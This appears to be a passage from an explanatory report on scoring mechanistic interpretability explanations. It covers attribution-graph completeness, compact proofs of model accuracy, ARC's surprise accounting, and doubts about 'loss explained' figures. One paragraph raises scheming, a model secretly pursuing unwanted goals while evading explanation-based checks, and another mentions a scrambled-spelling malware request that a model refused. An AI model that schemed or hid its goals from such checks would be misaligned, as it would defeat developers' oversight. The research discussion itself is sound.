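3. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through features alone, without starting at an error node.
4. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct inputs that don't come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes with more weight for those that influence the output more.

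Suppose a token activates one feature, which activates a second, which determines the output, and errors supply 20% of the input at each of the three steps. Completeness is 80%, because every node gets 80% of its input from explained sources. The replacement score is 0.8³, or about 51%, because it counts only the influence that can be traced from the output back to the token through all three steps.

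On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A set of separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of features, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores probably differ so much because the paths differ in length. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If each step kept 80% of the influence with the cross-layer transcoder and 78% with separate ones, paths of those lengths would keep about 60% and 40%, close to the reported replacement scores.

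Researchers also have to prune the graphs to make them readable, and *Circuit Tracing* counts the removed nodes as errors when it rescores the pruned graphs. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. With the default pruning setting, the graph had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and with a stricter setting it had 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

Locating the errors shows when an explanation has failed. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores partly to find prompts like this one.

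The scores don't measure mechanisms that the graph was never designed to include. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, because the attention patterns are fixed. This omission creates no error node, so it lowers neither score. A high score therefore applies only to the rest of the computation, with the attention patterns taken as given.

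An accurate reconstruction may also work differently from the original. To test this, the researchers started with a corrected model that produced identical outputs to the original, then changed features in both. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew substantially over later layers.

### Proving a bound from an explanation

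Averages and graphs describe how an explanation performs on the inputs tested. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They score the proof by the accuracy it guarantees and also measure how much computation is needed to check it. A good explanation should give a short proof that guarantees high accuracy.

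Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to.

One way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, which requires no understanding of how it works. The "cubic" proof treats attending and copying as separate operations. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, including the largest and the last, and assumes the worst-case order. The sub-cubic proof relies on more of the explanation and checks even less.

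The last column compares each guarantee with a predictor that always answers 63, which is right on 6.1% of inputs.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Computation (operations) | Share over a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 100% |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 95% |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 68% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than checking every input and loses less than 5 percentage points. The sub-cubic proof cuts computation by another factor of 16 but loses 25 more points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations, praises the method for rewarding both accuracy and simplicity. A recovered share rewards only accuracy, so an explanation can always score 100% by including the whole model.

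The remainder also means something different in a proof, which Gross and colleagues describe as a "pessimal ablation" that sets everything unexplained to the values that would do the most harm. When the head could no longer use position to choose what to attend to, the models' accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%. An ordinary ablation would therefore count the use of position as irrelevant, but a proof still has to allow for the most harm it could do.

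These allowances add up. Suppose ten unexplained components can each shift the output by up to 0.1. A proof that uses no information about how they interact has to allow for a total shift of 1.0. If they were independent and each typically shifted the output by 0.1, the typical total would be only about 0.32. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors and regard it as a key obstacle for the method. It makes the sub-cubic guarantee a poor estimate of how much of the mechanism is missing. The guarantee also depends on the proof technique. Without one mathematical refinement, a proof requiring about the same amount of computation guaranteed only 34.9%.

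### Counting surprise in bits

ARC supported the work on compact proofs but has proposed a less pessimistic alternative, heuristic explanations, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). A heuristic explanation doesn't have to prove anything. It can treat quantities as independent unless it gives a reason to think they are related, so it doesn't have to assume that small errors combine in the worst possible way.

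Surprise accounting scores such an explanation by adding two amounts:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise in the behaviour given the explanation.

The length of an explanation and the surprise it leaves are both measured in bits, and a lower total is better. ARC's example is a small circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. If each output were as unpredictable as a coin toss, the behaviour would contain 256 bits of surprise. Listing every output would leave no surprise, but the list would take 256 bits, so the total wouldn't improve. ARC's final explanation uses the structure of the circuit to bring the total down to 23 bits.

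A simplified version of this accounting applies to the rare behaviour that creates a gap of 5 nats on 0.1% of tokens. Over a million tokens, the gap totals 5,000 nats, or about 7,200 bits. A description of the missing mechanism is worth adding if it takes fewer bits than that. This comparison provides a threshold for when a remainder is large enough to investigate, which the average gap of 0.005 nats does not.

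Under this accounting, explaining behaviour that never appears in the data still doesn't raise the score. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a version of this problem for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. An explanation would have to include the scheming, even though it didn't affect the model's performance, while leaving out everything else that didn't affect performance. It isn't clear how a general score could distinguish the scheming from the rest.

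One reply in the discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* suggests first explaining the model's average loss, then adjusting that explanation to focus on the rare cases of interest. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC's current goal is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling can. This would be especially valuable for rare behaviour, because random samples may contain no examples of it.

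### Judging explanations by their use

Buck Shlegeris worked on causal scrubbing at Redwood Research. A few months after the experiments on induction heads and parentheses, he wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the "loss explained" percentages. He no longer knew what they meant, or whether a low figure indicated a wrong explanation or a mostly right one with minor omissions.

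Shlegeris would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had recovered 95% of the behaviour, though even this would depend on the lower reference, as the parenthesis experiment showed. For lower figures, he thought it plausible both that the explanations were already good enough for AI safety work and that they were too incomplete to be useful.

He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them. For example, a researcher might use an explanation to construct inputs that make the model fail, or to tell which of two mechanisms the model is using on a given input. The recovered share could still guide the search for explanations, but researchers would judge whether the search had worked by their success at these tasks. He compared this to language models, which developers train to predict text but judge largely by the quality of their answers. Goldowsky-Dill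 and colleagues similarly hope that even substantially incomplete explanations can help find inputs that make a model fail.

The proposal works only if better shares tend to go with better results in practice. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect, and some of it is discouraging. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAE designs on artificial data, and most of the designs reconstructed the data well but missed nearly all the true directions. Anyone who relied on the reconstruction score to get a list of a model's concepts would have been misled.

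Researchers who use SAEs also need reproducible features, and reconstruction is a poor guide to reproducibility. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared SAEs trained from different random starting points on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the learned directions kept becoming more alike for more than 1,000 passes. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity between directions from different runs is within 1.5% of that expected from random directions. Two SAEs with equally small remainders could give a researcher almost unrelated lists of features.

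The results from attribution graphs are more encouraging. For pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues calculated how strongly the first should influence the second, then removed the first from the original model and measured the effect on the second. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. This supports using the graphs to choose interventions, but it doesn't show whether graphs with higher completeness scores predict the effects better.

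To test directly whether explanations with larger recovered shares predict failures better, a researcher could take many explanations of the same behaviour, matched for size, and use each one to predict which new inputs the model will get wrong. The inputs would have to include rare cases, because an explanation that recovers 99.95% of average performance could still miss every failure that someone needs to predict.
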